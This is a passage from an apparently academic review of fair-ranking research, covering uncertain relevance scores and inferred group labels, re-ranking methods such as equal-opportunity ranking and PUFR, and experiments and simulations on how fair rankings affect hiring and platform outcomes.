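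The scores were worse than passing three of the five tests suggests. Their rank correlation with true relevance was 0.09 and 0.23 on the two artificial datasets and 0.27 on the Wikipedia articles. Rank correlation measures only order, so the scores barely put individual items in the right order. They passed the credibility test because, with about 10,000 test items, even a slight tendency in the right direction is statistically significant. Balagopalan and colleagues mention a correlation above 0.5 as a possible threshold, which the scores would have missed on all three datasets. The availability failure means less, because the true relevance came in whole grades and the model's scores were continuous.

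Wrong scores also distort fairness measurements. The next table gives one group's exposure per point of relevance divided by the other's, so 1 is even. The last two columns show this ratio after re-ranking with two of LinkedIn's algorithms, measured with inferred relevance.

| Dataset | True relevance | Inferred relevance | After DetConstSort | After DetCons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.942 | 0.953 | 1.023 | 1.020 |
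| Artificial, normal distribution | 3.420 | 3.407 | 3.131 | 1.420 |
| Artificial, heavy-tailed distribution | 2.180 | 2.210 | 2.154 | 1.901 |

In the first two rows, inferred relevance made the system look slightly fairer than it was. The error was larger when the groups were unequal in size. As the researchers varied the split in the heavy-tailed data from 50–50 to 90–10, the measured ratio ranged from 0.10 too low to 0.12 too high. Most of the ratios were above 1, so a value that was too low usually made the system look fairer.

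Re-ranking brought the ratio closer to 1 in every case, and on the normal data DetCons brought it much closer than DetConstSort did. Balagopalan and colleagues also suggest that re-ranking may reduce the measurement error, because in some cases the re-ranked list's ratio was statistically indistinguishable from the original list's ratio under true relevance. However, this compares two different lists. The re-ranked list may well be fairer, but its fairness is still measured with the same faulty scores.

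The study treated the relevance labels in its data as true merit, so it tested only how well clicks recover those labels. No dataset can show whether relevance, even if measured perfectly, is the right basis for deciding how much attention a job seeker deserves.

### Honest scores that hide good candidates

Scores can be right on average for every group and still keep one group out of the top places. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have the same distribution of true ability, with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The college knows group A's schools well and group B's poorly, so 80% of the variation in group A's test marks reflects real ability, but only 40% of the variation in group B's. The best estimate of an applicant's ability moves the mark towards the average according to how reliable it is:

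$$\text{score} = 50 + \text{reliability} \times (\text{mark} - 50)$$

An applicant with a mark of 70 gets a score of 66 if they are from group A and 58 if they are from group B. Neither score is biased, because a high mark from group B is more likely to be luck. But group B's scores bunch around 50, so fewer of them are high. In each group, 67 applicants have a true ability above 65, yet 47 in group A and only 9 in group B score above 65.

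The effect depends on how selective the college is. If it took everyone who scored above 45, it would admit 785 people from group B and 712 from group A. Sorting by raw marks would also reverse the effect at the top, because unreliable marks are more spread out. About 171 people in group B would have raw marks above 65, compared with 90 in group A.

*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, by Rastogi and Joachims, gives a starker example. A college has 500 places and 12,000 applicants, and staff read applications in ranked order. The majority group has 10,000 applicants, and the model gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the rest a 1% chance. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each a 10% chance. These probabilities are accurate, so about 200 minority applicants are qualified. But if staff read in order of these scores, they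 will fill the class before reading any minority applications.

Reserving places by group size hardly helps, since most of the minority applications that staff would then read come from unqualified people. Rastogi and Joachims propose a different standard, equal-opportunity ranking. Adding up a group's probabilities gives the number of relevant candidates it can be expected to contain, written nRel. At every prefix k, the list should include the same fraction of each group's relevant candidates:

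$$\frac{\text{nRel}(A \text{ in top } k)}{\text{nRel}(A)} = \frac{\text{nRel}(B \text{ in top } k)}{\text{nRel}(B)}$$

A lottery among all applicants would have this property on average, because staff would be equally likely to read any qualified person's application. But it would waste most of the staff's time. Equal-opportunity ranking keeps the lottery's balance between groups while sorting each group by score.

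The cost can be worked out for the college, if staff recognise every qualified applicant they read and stop when the class is full:

| Order of reading | Applications read | Qualified majority applicants admitted | Qualified minority applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By score | 556 | 500 of 990 (51%) | 0 of 200 |
| In proportion to group size | 652 | 489 (49%) | 11 (5%) |
| Equal-opportunity ranking | 1,303 | 416 (42%) | 84 (42%) |
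| Lottery | 5,042 | 416 (42%) | 84 (42%) |

Equal-opportunity ranking requires more than twice as much reading as sorting by score, but only about a quarter as much as a lottery. Almost all the extra reading comes from the 840 minority applications, nine in ten of which are from unqualified people.

The algorithm takes the best remaining candidate from whichever group leaves the two fractions closest together. In another of Rastogi and Joachims's examples, doctors look for patients eligible for a medical trial. Group A has had many diagnostic tests and group B has had few, but each is expected to contain four eligible patients. The best three patients in group A have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the best two in group B have 0.6 each. Choosing from A first would create a gap of 0.9/4, or 22.5 percentage points. Choosing from B would create a gap of only 15 points, so the algorithm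 starts with B. It then picks a patient from A, which cuts the gap to 7.5 points, and then one more from each group. These four patients include 3.0 eligible ones on average, compared with 3.3 when sorting by score and 3.2 when places are proportional to group size.

Rastogi and Joachims prove that the gap never exceeds a limit they can calculate in advance, which is 18.75 points in this example. In 100 simulations with about 30 candidates per group and very unequal uncertainty, the gaps over the whole list added up to 1.07 for equal-opportunity ranking, compared with 15.41 for sorting by score, 13.33 for FA\*IR, 11.09 for proportional shares and 9.23 for an exposure-based method. Equal-opportunity ranking kept 86% of sorting's advantage over a random order, and more than 99% when both groups were measured well. The gap also stayed near zero on American census records, where the researchers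 estimated the probabilities from data and checked the result against people's real incomes.

This remedy assumes that the probabilities are accurate within each group, so that about 60% of the women given a 60% chance are qualified. If a model overrates the most promising women and underrates the others, the top of the list will seem to contain its full share of qualified women when it has too few. Rastogi and Joachims also assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that each person belongs to one group. The remedy still ranks people within a group by score, so a qualified applicant with a poor record can remain near the bottom.

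Reading more applications from the poorly measured group has a lasting benefit because it gives the college new data about that group, which can make the next model's predictions more certain. If staff never read those applications, the college won't get the data it needs to improve the model.

The same team tried using the standard to audit Amazon search results and found signs that Amazon might be favouring its own brands at some points in the list. But the team estimated relevance from product titles, while Amazon's system may also use descriptions and star ratings, so the test couldn't show whether the ranking was unfair.

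### Moving scores within their margin of error

In *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking*, Heuss, Cohen and colleagues (2023) instead use uncertainty to make a list fairer with little loss of relevance. If a model's scores are too uncertain to show which of two documents is more relevant, swapping them is unlikely to harm the searcher.

Their method, PUFR, raises every protected document's score and lowers every other document's score by a multiple α of the score's own standard deviation σ:

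$$\text{new score} = \begin{cases} \mu + \alpha\sigma & \text{if protected} \\ \mu - \alpha\sigma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where μ is the original score. It then limits the changes so that no document overtakes another in its own group. Suppose an unprotected document scores 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a protected one scores 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.04. With α = 1, the scores become 0.75 and 0.78, and the two documents swap places. If the model were more certain, with standard deviations of 0.01, they would stay where they were.

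Most ranking models give only a single score, so Heuss and colleagues estimate σ without retraining the model. They make many slightly different copies of its last layer and measure how much the scores vary.

A test of PUFR used 215 web searches unrelated to gender. The protected group consisted of documents without gendered content, so the test concerned what searchers read rather than how the system treated people. With nDCG allowed to fall from 0.32 to no lower than 0.31, PUFR raised a measure of neutrality in the top ten from 0.858 to 0.938, compared with 0.898 for FA\*IR and 0.920 for the best method that built fairness into training.

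It is less clear how much of this came from the uncertainty estimates, because shifting all scores by the same amount worked almost as well for the top ten. The individual estimates helped mainly further down the list. PUFR also needed an α of 2.5 to get this result, and 7 when the researchers allowed a larger loss of utility. Seven standard deviations is far beyond any ordinary margin of error, so at that setting the method overrides scores even where the model's estimated uncertainty was low.

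If PUFR were used to rank people, it would also treat uncertainty differently depending on the candidate's group. The more uncertain the model's score for a candidate, the further PUFR would raise them if they are in the protected group, or lower them if they aren't. It doesn't ensure that the list contains the same share of each group's good candidates.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

All of these corrections need group labels, which many organisations don't have, so some infer them. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Celis, 2020) reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimates borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses to check whether lenders treat them fairly.

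A tool that infers group labels can be very accurate overall and still mislabel many of the people it places in a small group. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidates are Hispanic, and a tool recognises 80% of them and mistakes only 2% of the others for Hispanic. It is right about 97.5% of the time. But it labels 24 Hispanic candidates and 19 others as Hispanic, so 44% of the people with that label are wrongly labelled. A re-ranking program that reserves places for Hispanic candidates will fill them with the highest scorers labelled Hispanic. Where the majority has higher scores, the wrongly labelled candidates will tend to get those places.

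Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, used five tools to test how much such mistakes matter. EthCNN, Ethnicolr and NamePrism infer race or ethnicity from a name, Genderize infers gender from a name, and DeepFace infers both from a photograph. To see what errors the tools make, they ran the name-based ones on North Carolina voter records and DeepFace on labelled faces. The tools tended to classify members of minorities as White, and DeepFace tended to classify women as men.

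The first simulations used three or four groups of 1,000 people each, re-ranked the list with DetConstSort, and varied the accuracy of the labels. The less accurate the labels were, the less fair the result was, and in some cases it was less fair than the uncorrected list. Utility hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only the quality of the results would not notice the loss of fairness.

The researchers then used three real rankings: 3,251 chess players by official rating, 3,308 startup founders by money raised and 1,115 equestrians by official rating. The people ranked had stated their own gender. Three crowdworkers judged each person's race from a photograph, and the researchers kept the label if at least two agreed. They therefore call these labels "perceived" race rather than true race.

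With the correct labels, DetConstSort made representation nearly proportional in all three rankings. With inferred labels, the results varied:

- **Chess players.** Every re-ranking was much less fair than the one with correct labels, and the one that used EthCNN was less fair than the original list. EthCNN had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. As a result, Hispanic men had even less representation than before the correction. The tools also labelled some high-scoring men as women, so actual women moved up less than they should have and received less attention than in the original list.
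- **Startup founders.** The original list was already fairly balanced. NamePrism labelled three high-scoring Black men as Asian or White, so the program moved two low-scoring Black men to very high places to make up the apparent shortage. In the end, Black men were over-represented.
- **Equestrians.** The re-ranked lists were close to the best achievable on average, but most tools labelled Asian men as White, leaving them as under-represented as before. Some White women moved up sharply because the tools had labelled them as Asian men. Hispanic men, who had not been at a disadvantage in the original list, became disadvantaged.

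These harms sometimes came from only two or three mistakes near the top. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal such mistakes, and neither does an average measure of fairness, as the equestrian ranking shows. An operator would need the true labels to find them, but operators guess labels because they don't have the true ones.

### Allowing for wrong labels

A program can use the tool's uncertainty instead of its best guess. If the tool gives someone a 60% chance of belonging to a group, that person counts as 0.6 of a member. Mehrotra and Celis apply this to choosing a shortlist of n people. With $q_{i\ell}$ for the probability that candidate i belongs to group ℓ, and $x_i$ equal to 1 if the program selects that candidate and 0 otherwise, they require

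$$L_\ell - \delta n \le \sum_i q_{i\ell}\, x_i \le U_\ell + \delta n$$

where L and U are the minimum and maximum for the group and δ is a small tolerance.

One of their simulations shows why this helps. The program had to choose 50 minority and 50 majority candidates from a pool of 500. Scores had the same distribution in both groups. The labelling tool estimated a chance of around 60% of belonging to the minority for about 64% of the candidates, and around 5% for the rest. A program that relies on best guesses counts everyone with a 60% chance as a minority candidate and selects 50 of them. Only about 30 of these belong to the minority, plus two or three of the other 50, which is fewer than the roughly 40 it would have chosen without any rule. To expect 50 minority candidates, it has to select about 82 people with the 60% chance.

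On a fairness measure where 1 is perfect, the rankings scored about 0.81 with no rule, below 0.7 when the program enforced equal shares using its best guesses of group labels, and above 0.92 when it used the probabilities instead.

Mehrotra and Celis guarantee that the shortlist comes close to the true targets with a failure probability of at most $4p\,e^{-\delta^2 n/3}$, where $p$ is the number of groups, $n$ is the size of the shortlist and $\delta$ is the tolerance. This guarantee is weak for short lists. With two groups and a tolerance of 10%, the bound drops below 5% only when the shortlist has more than about 1,500 people. For 100 people, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, although the method worked well at that size in the simulation.

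The probabilities must also take each candidate's score into account. Suppose 80% of the people labelled "minority" really belong to the minority, but majority candidates tend to have higher scores. The wrongly labelled people will then be concentrated near the top, where the program makes its selection, so fewer than 80% of the people labelled "minority" there will belong to the minority. In a second simulation, the researchers flipped a growing share of race labels at random. Fairness fell towards 0.74, the level with no rule, when the probabilities reflected only the labels. When they reflected scores and qualifications, it stayed above 0.94 even if the labels were no better than random, because the program could infer race from the scores and qualifications. An employer might find it hard to defend a system that treats a low score as evidence that someone is Black.

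Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, extended the approach to whole rankings by limiting the expected number from each group in the first $k$ places, for every $k$. The limits are looser near the top, where guarantees are harder to give. If everyone has a 50% chance of belonging to either group, the first two candidates will belong to the same group half the time, however they are ranked. The number from one group in the first ten places typically differs from five by about 1.6, or 32%. In the first hundred places, it differs from 50 by about 5, or 10%. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method can make the relative error shrink much faster than $1/\sqrt{k}$.

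They tested the method on lists of 25 candidates drawn from pools of 500, with equal representation as the target. The standard algorithms, including DetGreedy, used each candidate's most likely group. A score of 1 on the fairness measure is again perfect.

| Data | Noise-tolerant ranking | Standard re-ranking on guessed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, more errors for the minority | 0.81 | At most 0.68 with strict limits |
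| Google images of workers, gender inferred from the picture | 0.81 | At most 0.77 |
| Chess players, gender and race inferred from names | 0.67 | 0.61 |

In the artificial data, the uncorrected list scored about 0.75, so standard re-ranking made it less fair. The noise-tolerant method kept at least 98% of the maximum utility. Mehrotra and Vishnoi used the same chess data as Ghosh and colleagues, but found that even standard re-ranking improved on the original order. The two results are compatible because Mehrotra and Vishnoi aimed for equal rather than proportional shares and combined all non-White players into one category, so confusing Asian and Hispanic names would not put a player in the wrong group.

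The method assumes that the operator knows each person's probabilities and that errors for different people are independent. Both are true if a platform flips some labels at random to protect privacy, since it chooses the flipping rate. They are less likely to be true when a tool infers labels from names, because a tool that misclassifies one surname will make the same mistake for everyone who has it. The probabilities in the chess test were also far off. Of the players whom the tools rated more than 75% likely to be non-White men, only 31% were. The method still did best, which suggests that it can tolerate poor estimates, but its guarantee doesn't cover that case. The team set the limits in these tests by a rule of thumb, because the theoretical ones are too loose to constrain a list of 25.

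Ghosh and colleagues raised two objections to methods of this kind. The first is that such methods would be fair only on average over many lists, which might be acceptable for online dating but not for hiring. This is only partly true of the methods of Mehrotra and Celis and of Mehrotra and Vishnoi, whose guarantees hold for each list with high probability. But because of the $1/\sqrt{k}$ limit, the objection still applies to short lists, such as a recruiter's first page. The second objection is that the operator may be unable to find out how often the tool is wrong for each group. Both methods still have this problem because they take the probabilities as an input.

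### Measuring or correcting without labels

To measure fairness, an operator needs only each group's share of the list, not the group of every person in it. In the example of the 1,000 candidates, counting labels gives 43 Hispanic people instead of 30. But if the operator knows that the tool finds 80% of Hispanic candidates and mislabels 2% of the others, it can solve for the true share:

$$\frac{0.0434 - 0.02}{0.80 - 0.02} = 0.03$$

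This is a simple form of quantification, a family of methods that estimate a group's size without having to classify each member correctly. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris, 2025) introduces a fairness estimate based on quantification that works with more than two groups and across many queries. It was more accurate than existing methods for the various attributes tested. The estimate can show that a list has too few members of a group, but it doesn't identify whom to move up.

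Another option is to re-rank without using group labels. *Fairness in Ranking: Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* (2024) adds random noise to the order using the Mallows model, a distribution in which lists closer to the original are more likely. A completely random order would give every group its share of the pool on average, so some randomness moves the list in that direction for all groups, including ones the operator hasn't thought of. In one experiment, DetConstSort and other algorithms balanced a list by age and sex, and the researchers then checked its balance by housing status, which the algorithms had not used and so offered no guarantee for. The random method performed well against them when the constraints were noisy. But it can't guarantee any particular group a share either, and it displaces strong candidates whether or not they benefited from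 a bias.

The remaining alternative is to ask people which group they belong to. Ghosh and colleagues recommend choosing the categories carefully, because a group that isn't on the form can't benefit from a correction. The right label also depends on the source of the bias. Airbnb uses perceived race when it looks for discrimination by hosts, because hosts react to the race they think a guest is. A program meant to make up for unequal schooling would have more reason to use what people say about themselves. If candidates are unwilling to give this information or could be harmed by its misuse, Ghosh and colleagues argue that designers should ask whether to rank them with an algorithm at all.

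## What happens after the list is shown

Even with accurate scores and labels, a fair-ranking method controls only the order in which a platform shows candidates, not what viewers do next. In their critical review, Patro and colleagues mainly argue that a fair division of places need not give fair outcomes, because a place is valuable only if it leads to a job, a sale or a reader. Most methods judge one list at a time, or add up exposure over many lists as if every showing were worth the same. The review's small invented examples prove that fair placement can lead to unfair outcomes, but they don't measure how often this happens or how large the gaps are.

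### When equal exposure has unequal value

Suppose a platform shows three workers to each of two employers. On average, employers give 60% of their attention to first place, 30% to second and 10% to third. Workers A, B and C are in the red group, and D, E and F are in the blue group. The first employer sees A, D, E and the second sees F, B, C, so each group gets the same total exposure. But the second employer discriminates against blue workers, so they skip F and treat B and C as if they were ranked first and second.

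| | Red group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure by place in the lists | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Attention the workers actually get | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4 |

The platform's records show the two groups as equal, but the red group gets almost four times as much attention. Reordering the second list can't help the blue workers. To bring the totals close together, at 1.0 for the blue group and 0.9 for the red group, the platform would have to show the first employer only blue workers. Worker A would then lose a place because of somebody else's prejudice.

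The impact-based method of Saito and Joachims could detect part of this problem, because it multiplies exposure by relevance to each searcher. If the platform learned relevance separately for each employer, blue workers would count as irrelevant to the second employer. But the method would treat that employer's prejudice as an ordinary preference and favor showing those workers to other employers.

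Equal exposure can also bring unequal benefits if interest fades over time. Two news agencies, A and B, publish equally good articles about the same event. The first article in the list gets 60% of the attention and the second gets 40%. The platform puts A's article first, then reverses the order for the next showing, so both agencies have a total exposure of 1.0. But by the second showing, half the interest has gone because many readers already know the news, so exposure is worth half as much. A gets 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 and B gets 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

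If interest kept halving with every showing, B could stay first from then on and never quite catch up. Patro and colleagues suggest weighting each showing by how much it is worth at the time. For news, this would mean making exposure fair at the first showing, for example by showing each order to half the readers. The same problem affects job seekers who reach the top of a list after the employer has filled the vacancy, and restaurants that reach it outside mealtimes.

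### Attention that moves on

Online shops often put a panel of similar items on each product's page. In the review's example, a shop recommends five items equally often, so each gets 20% of the visitors. One fifth of the visitors to each page then move on to the two items in its panel, half to each. Every item therefore loses 4 percentage points and gains 2 for each panel it appears in.

| Item | Panels that include it | Share before | Share after |
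|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 20% | 18% |
| b | 4 | 20% | 24% |
| c | 4 | 20% | 24% |
| d | 1 | 20% | 18% |
| e | 0 | 20% | 16% |

Items b and c end up with 50% more visitors than e. If a fifth of the visitors then follow another link, the gap between the items' shares widens, with the lowest at 12.8% and the highest at 26.8%. With these panels, the shop can equalise the shares after one step only by making the main recommendations unequal: 25% for e, about 23% each for a and d, and about 14% each for b and c. Putting every item in two panels would be simpler, if there are suitable matches.

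Advertisements and editors' picks redirect attention in the same way, and so do search engines and price-comparison sites that send people straight to one product. A platform doesn't control these outside sources. Patro and colleagues leave open whether the platform should make up for the resulting inequality or accept it as part of free competition.

### Providers who adapt to the rule

Sellers and other providers also react to a ranking rule, and some rules reward them for gaming it. Suppose providers A and B each have two equally relevant items, and a system that recommends one item at a time shows each of the four 25% of the time. If A lists a copy of one item under a new name and the system can't recognise it, each of the five items is shown 20% of the time, so A's share rises from 50% to 60% and B's falls to 40%. With ten copies, A would have 12 of the 14 items and 86% of the recommendations.

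*Incentives for Item Duplication Under Fair Ranking Policies* (Di Nunzio, Fabris and colleagues, 2021) found that fair-ranking policies can encourage providers to duplicate their items more than policies concerned only with relevance do. If a system always recommended the highest-scoring item, providers would have much less reason to make copies, because a copy of the top item would gain them nothing new and a copy of a weaker item would never appear. Duplication leaves searchers with more redundant results to look through. The researchers also consider the extra exposure unfair to providers who don't copy, a problem they think the reasoning behind common fairness measures overlooks.

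Patro and colleagues suggest basing relevance partly on features that are hard to copy, such as a video's views or a product's reviews. But this would also hold back honest newcomers, who have few views or reviews. Alternatively, the platform could divide exposure among providers rather than items, but a provider could then open several accounts.

Some of the people being ranked strategically hide information. If a college makes an admissions test optional to be fair to applicants who can't take it, applicants who did badly can leave out their scores. Others work harder or change what they produce, as when a restaurant improves its food or a video maker copies a popular style. Giving everyone equal exposure reduces the reward for improving a restaurant as well as for posting fake reviews. The platform may also compete in its own list, with access to sales data that other sellers can't see.

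### The TaskRabbit experiment

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested whether a fairer list changes whom people choose. They recruited 1,079 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and asked them to act as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten candidates, one each for moving help, event staffing and shopping, and ranked their top four from each list.

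The candidates came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers. The researchers searched in different places until they had three sets of ten candidates, each with three women and with most of the women ranked in the lower half, because the correction would have changed little in a list that was already balanced. To rule out racial bias, they gave every candidate a new name common among white Americans. They also showed how many tasks each person had completed, the percentage of positive reviews and a reliability figure.

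| Set | Tasks completed by the three women | Tasks completed by the seven men | Women's places on TaskRabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 41 and 141 | 48 to 634 | 4, 7, 10 |
| 2 | 2, 3 and 10 | 0 to 6 | 6, 8, 10 |
| 3 | None | 0 to 2 | 8, 9, 10 |

The researchers paired sets with jobs at random, so each set appeared with every job. Participants saw either TaskRabbit's own order, a random order or a fair order that put the women second, fourth and sixth. Sühr and colleagues say DetGreedy produced the fair order with a target of 42% women, the share on TaskRabbit. But DetGreedy as LinkedIn defined it would put the women third, fifth and eighth in all three sets, so the experiment tested a stronger correction than the algorithm would make.

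| Job | Women's share of | TaskRabbit order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | First choices | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| | All four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | First choices | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| | All four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | First choices | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| | All four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

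Three in ten candidates were women, so choosing blindly would give 30% in every row. The fair order brought first choices close to that figure for all three jobs. For moving jobs, a random order produced about two thirds of the gain, which suggests that much of the original gap came from TaskRabbit's order. The effect on all four choices was much smaller, about one extra woman per five shortlists for moving jobs. The correction would therefore matter more to a customer who hires the first choice than to a company that interviews all four.

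The effect of the fair order also depended on the candidates' records. Averaged over the three jobs, it raised women's share of all four choices from 18% to 24% in set 3, where the women's records were much like the men's and their main disadvantage was being ranked low. In set 1, where the men had completed far more tasks, the share rose from 18% to 22%. In set 2 it rose only from 46% to 47%, because participants were already choosing the women far more often than they would have by chance.

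First choices followed a different pattern. In set 2, women's share of first choices for moving jobs rose from 25% to 61%. The most experienced person in that set was a woman who had completed ten tasks, and the fair order moved her from sixth place to second. But figures for a single set and job are imprecise because they come from only about 60 participants.

The researchers repeated the experiment with every candidate's gender swapped to separate the effect of gender from that of the records. Three men now had the records and places that had belonged to the three women. The next table gives the minority's share of all four choices.

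| Job | Women as minority: TaskRabbit order | Fair order | Men as minority: TaskRabbit order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 23.3% | 28.5% | 26.2% | 30.9% |
| Event staffing | 29.9% | 32.4% | 25.4% | 27.6% |
| Shopping | 28.5% | 32.9% | 25.6% | 28.7% |

When men and women had identical records, men did better in moving jobs and women did better in the other two. The fair order helped both minorities, and the researchers found no significant difference in how much it helped each. The participants' preferences remained, since women in moving jobs still did worse than men in the same position.

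Some participants applied their own fairness rules. In a sample of 100 longer comments, about 12% described trying to balance men and women, and 35% preferred to treat similar people alike regardless of gender. A few favoured one group for one job and made up for it in another. Such people can counteract a correction because they may stop choosing women once they think they have picked enough.

These participants were not real employers. They received 85 cents, including a bonus, for about six minutes' work and never had to deal with the person they chose. The researchers also told them that the ranking algorithm had access to full résumés, which encouraged them to trust its order. But all ten candidates fitted on one screen, so a low place probably did less harm than it would in a list several pages long. The experiment shows that order and job type can both affect choices, but the percentages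 may differ in real hiring.

### Recruiters at work

Professional recruiters in Denmark chose a more balanced set of people than an algorithm gave them. At the job portal Jobindex, a program suggests 100 CVs for each vacancy. Recruiters can look through these and then search the database themselves, or skip the suggestions. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates.

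| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top suggestions, as many as the recruiter contacted | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the suggestions | 0.85 |
| – from among the suggestions | 0.79 |
| – found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the program together produce the fairest lists. This may be too strong, because recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, often based on the vacancy's difficulty and industry. Those vacancies might have had more balanced results even without the suggestions. The rates also compare women and men in the whole database, not those qualified for each job, so a ratio below 1 could partly reflect which occupations were hiring.

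It is also unclear how the recruiters narrowed the gap. They may have wanted a more diverse shortlist, as Kaya and Bogers suggest, although Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters. Or they may have noticed qualifications that the program undervalued. More balanced shortlists did not get fewer positive replies from candidates, but Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired.

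### Gaps that grow over time

A correction can meet its target in every list while the inequality it was meant to reduce keeps growing. In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022), Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues simulated a social network that suggests people to connect with. The network had 1,000 members, and the 65% in the majority group started with about 30% more connections on average than the rest.

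The simulation ran for 2,500 steps. At each step, some members received a list of 20 suggestions. Members with many connections received lists more often and accepted more of the suggestions. Two members were also more likely to connect if they were similar or had connections in common.

Without a correction, the majority's lead doubled to about 60%. The researchers then required equal average exposure, using the type of constraint Singh and Joachims proposed. This cut the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of the members. The gap in connections still widened, but more slowly, and minority members finished with an average of only two more connections than without the correction.

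A second correction equalised the groups' average chance of gaining a connection from each list. It worked slightly better, but the majority still gained 68.7% of the new connections, counting both people in each pair. The correction controlled only who appeared in the lists, and majority members were asking for suggestions more often and accepting more of them.

A simpler model shows why equal exposure falls short. New members join one at a time, and a share r of them belong to the minority. The system suggests existing members until the newcomer connects with one. A newcomer accepts a suggestion from their own group with probability p and one from the other group with probability 1 − p. If the system suggests each group in proportion to its size, the minority's long-run share of all connections is

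$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + r\,\frac{rp}{rp+(1-r)(1-p)} - (1-r)\,\frac{(1-r)p}{(1-r)p+r(1-p)}\right)$$

Suppose r is 0.35 and p is 0.7. Majority newcomers see minority members in 35% of suggestions but accept them less often, so only 19% connect with one. Among minority newcomers, 56% do. Across all newcomers, the figure is 32%. Counting both ends of each new connection, the minority's share is 33.3%. That share would be 32.2% with no correction and 35% if members of both groups had equally large networks on average, so equal exposure closes less than half the gap.

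Akpinar and colleagues prove that the system can close the gap completely in this model if it keeps adjusting its suggestions as the network changes, so that 35% of newcomers' connections are with minority members. This works only because newcomers arrive in fixed proportions. In the larger simulation, the platform would also have to account for the difference in how often members ask for suggestions.

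The results depend on the assumption that well-connected people keep looking for more connections, though the researchers acknowledge that some may stop. They also chose the strengths of the effects themselves, so the simulation can't predict how fast a gap would grow on a real network.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) applies the same idea of continual adjustment to recommendation in general. It separates the quick decisions about each list from the slower choice of an exposure target. The target may temporarily give a disadvantaged group extra exposure if this prevents a larger gap later, even though the lists become somewhat less useful to searchers.

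### A live trial of extra exposure

Saito and Joachims expected providers to leave a platform if its ranking made them worse off than a random order would. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) tested a related idea on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job platform where recruiters message candidates. The test gave more exposure to candidates whom recruiters rarely contacted, with the aim of keeping them on the site rather than treating groups equally.

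The method raised the score of anyone who had recently received fewer than three messages, provided that they were a reasonable match for the job:

$$\text{new score} = \text{score} + \beta\gamma^{n}$$

Here β is the basic boost and n is the number of times the person has already appeared near the top of recruiters' lists. The factor γ makes the boost smaller as n grows, so the extra exposure doesn't all go to the same few people.

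For four weeks in late 2025, about 3,000 recruiters saw the adjusted lists and about 3,000 saw the usual ones. In the group exposed to the adjusted lists, the odds that a user would stop visiting the site were 4% lower (p = 0.13) and matches were 5.4% higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. There was no sign that the change drove companies away, although a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

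Most users appeared in both kinds of list, because the researchers randomly assigned recruiters, not job seekers. This probably made the groups look more alike than they would have if the whole site had switched. Restricting the analysis to people who appeared in only one kind of list gave a similar but even less certain estimate. Ute and colleagues also didn't check whether the boosted users received more messages, so it is unclear whether the boost failed to bring them more messages or whether more messages did little to keep them on the site.

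### How far researchers have taken up the proposed remedy

Patro and colleagues recommend algorithmic impact assessment, which means tracking a system's effects after launch and finding out who is responsible for any harm. They want the people affected to take part, because researchers may otherwise study only the effects their usual methods can measure. They also call for simulations of long-term effects and, as described earlier, much richer data.

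Simulation has attracted the most work, probably because researchers can do it without a platform's cooperation. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes studies that simulated more diverse rankings before anyone deployed them. The results, however, depend on what the programmer assumes about people. *FairSense* (2025) partly addresses this problem for machine-learning systems in general by running a simulation under many combinations of settings to find which settings most affect long-term fairness. A developer then knows which assumptions to check first against real behaviour. The method can't reveal an effect that nobody put into the model, such as sellers copying their own listings.

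Researchers have made some progress on participation. For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Kaya and Bogers held 40 interviews with recruiters, other recruitment agency staff, job seekers and companies. They used the findings to choose the fairness measure for their study of Jobindex. Interviews can show which outcomes people care about, but those outcomes still have to be measured.

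Access to data remains the main obstacle. The Jobindex and Wantedly studies both relied on company staff. Only the team member employed by Jobindex could see the company's records, and Wantedly's privacy and commercial rules limit what the researchers can release. Outsiders get limited help from the law. Patro and colleagues point out that European guidelines on ranking transparency don't require platforms to disclose their algorithms if this would help people manipulate the results. Under another set of guidelines, developers should check that a system works as intended throughout its life, but a platform could interpret "intended" narrowly enough to ignore long-term effects.

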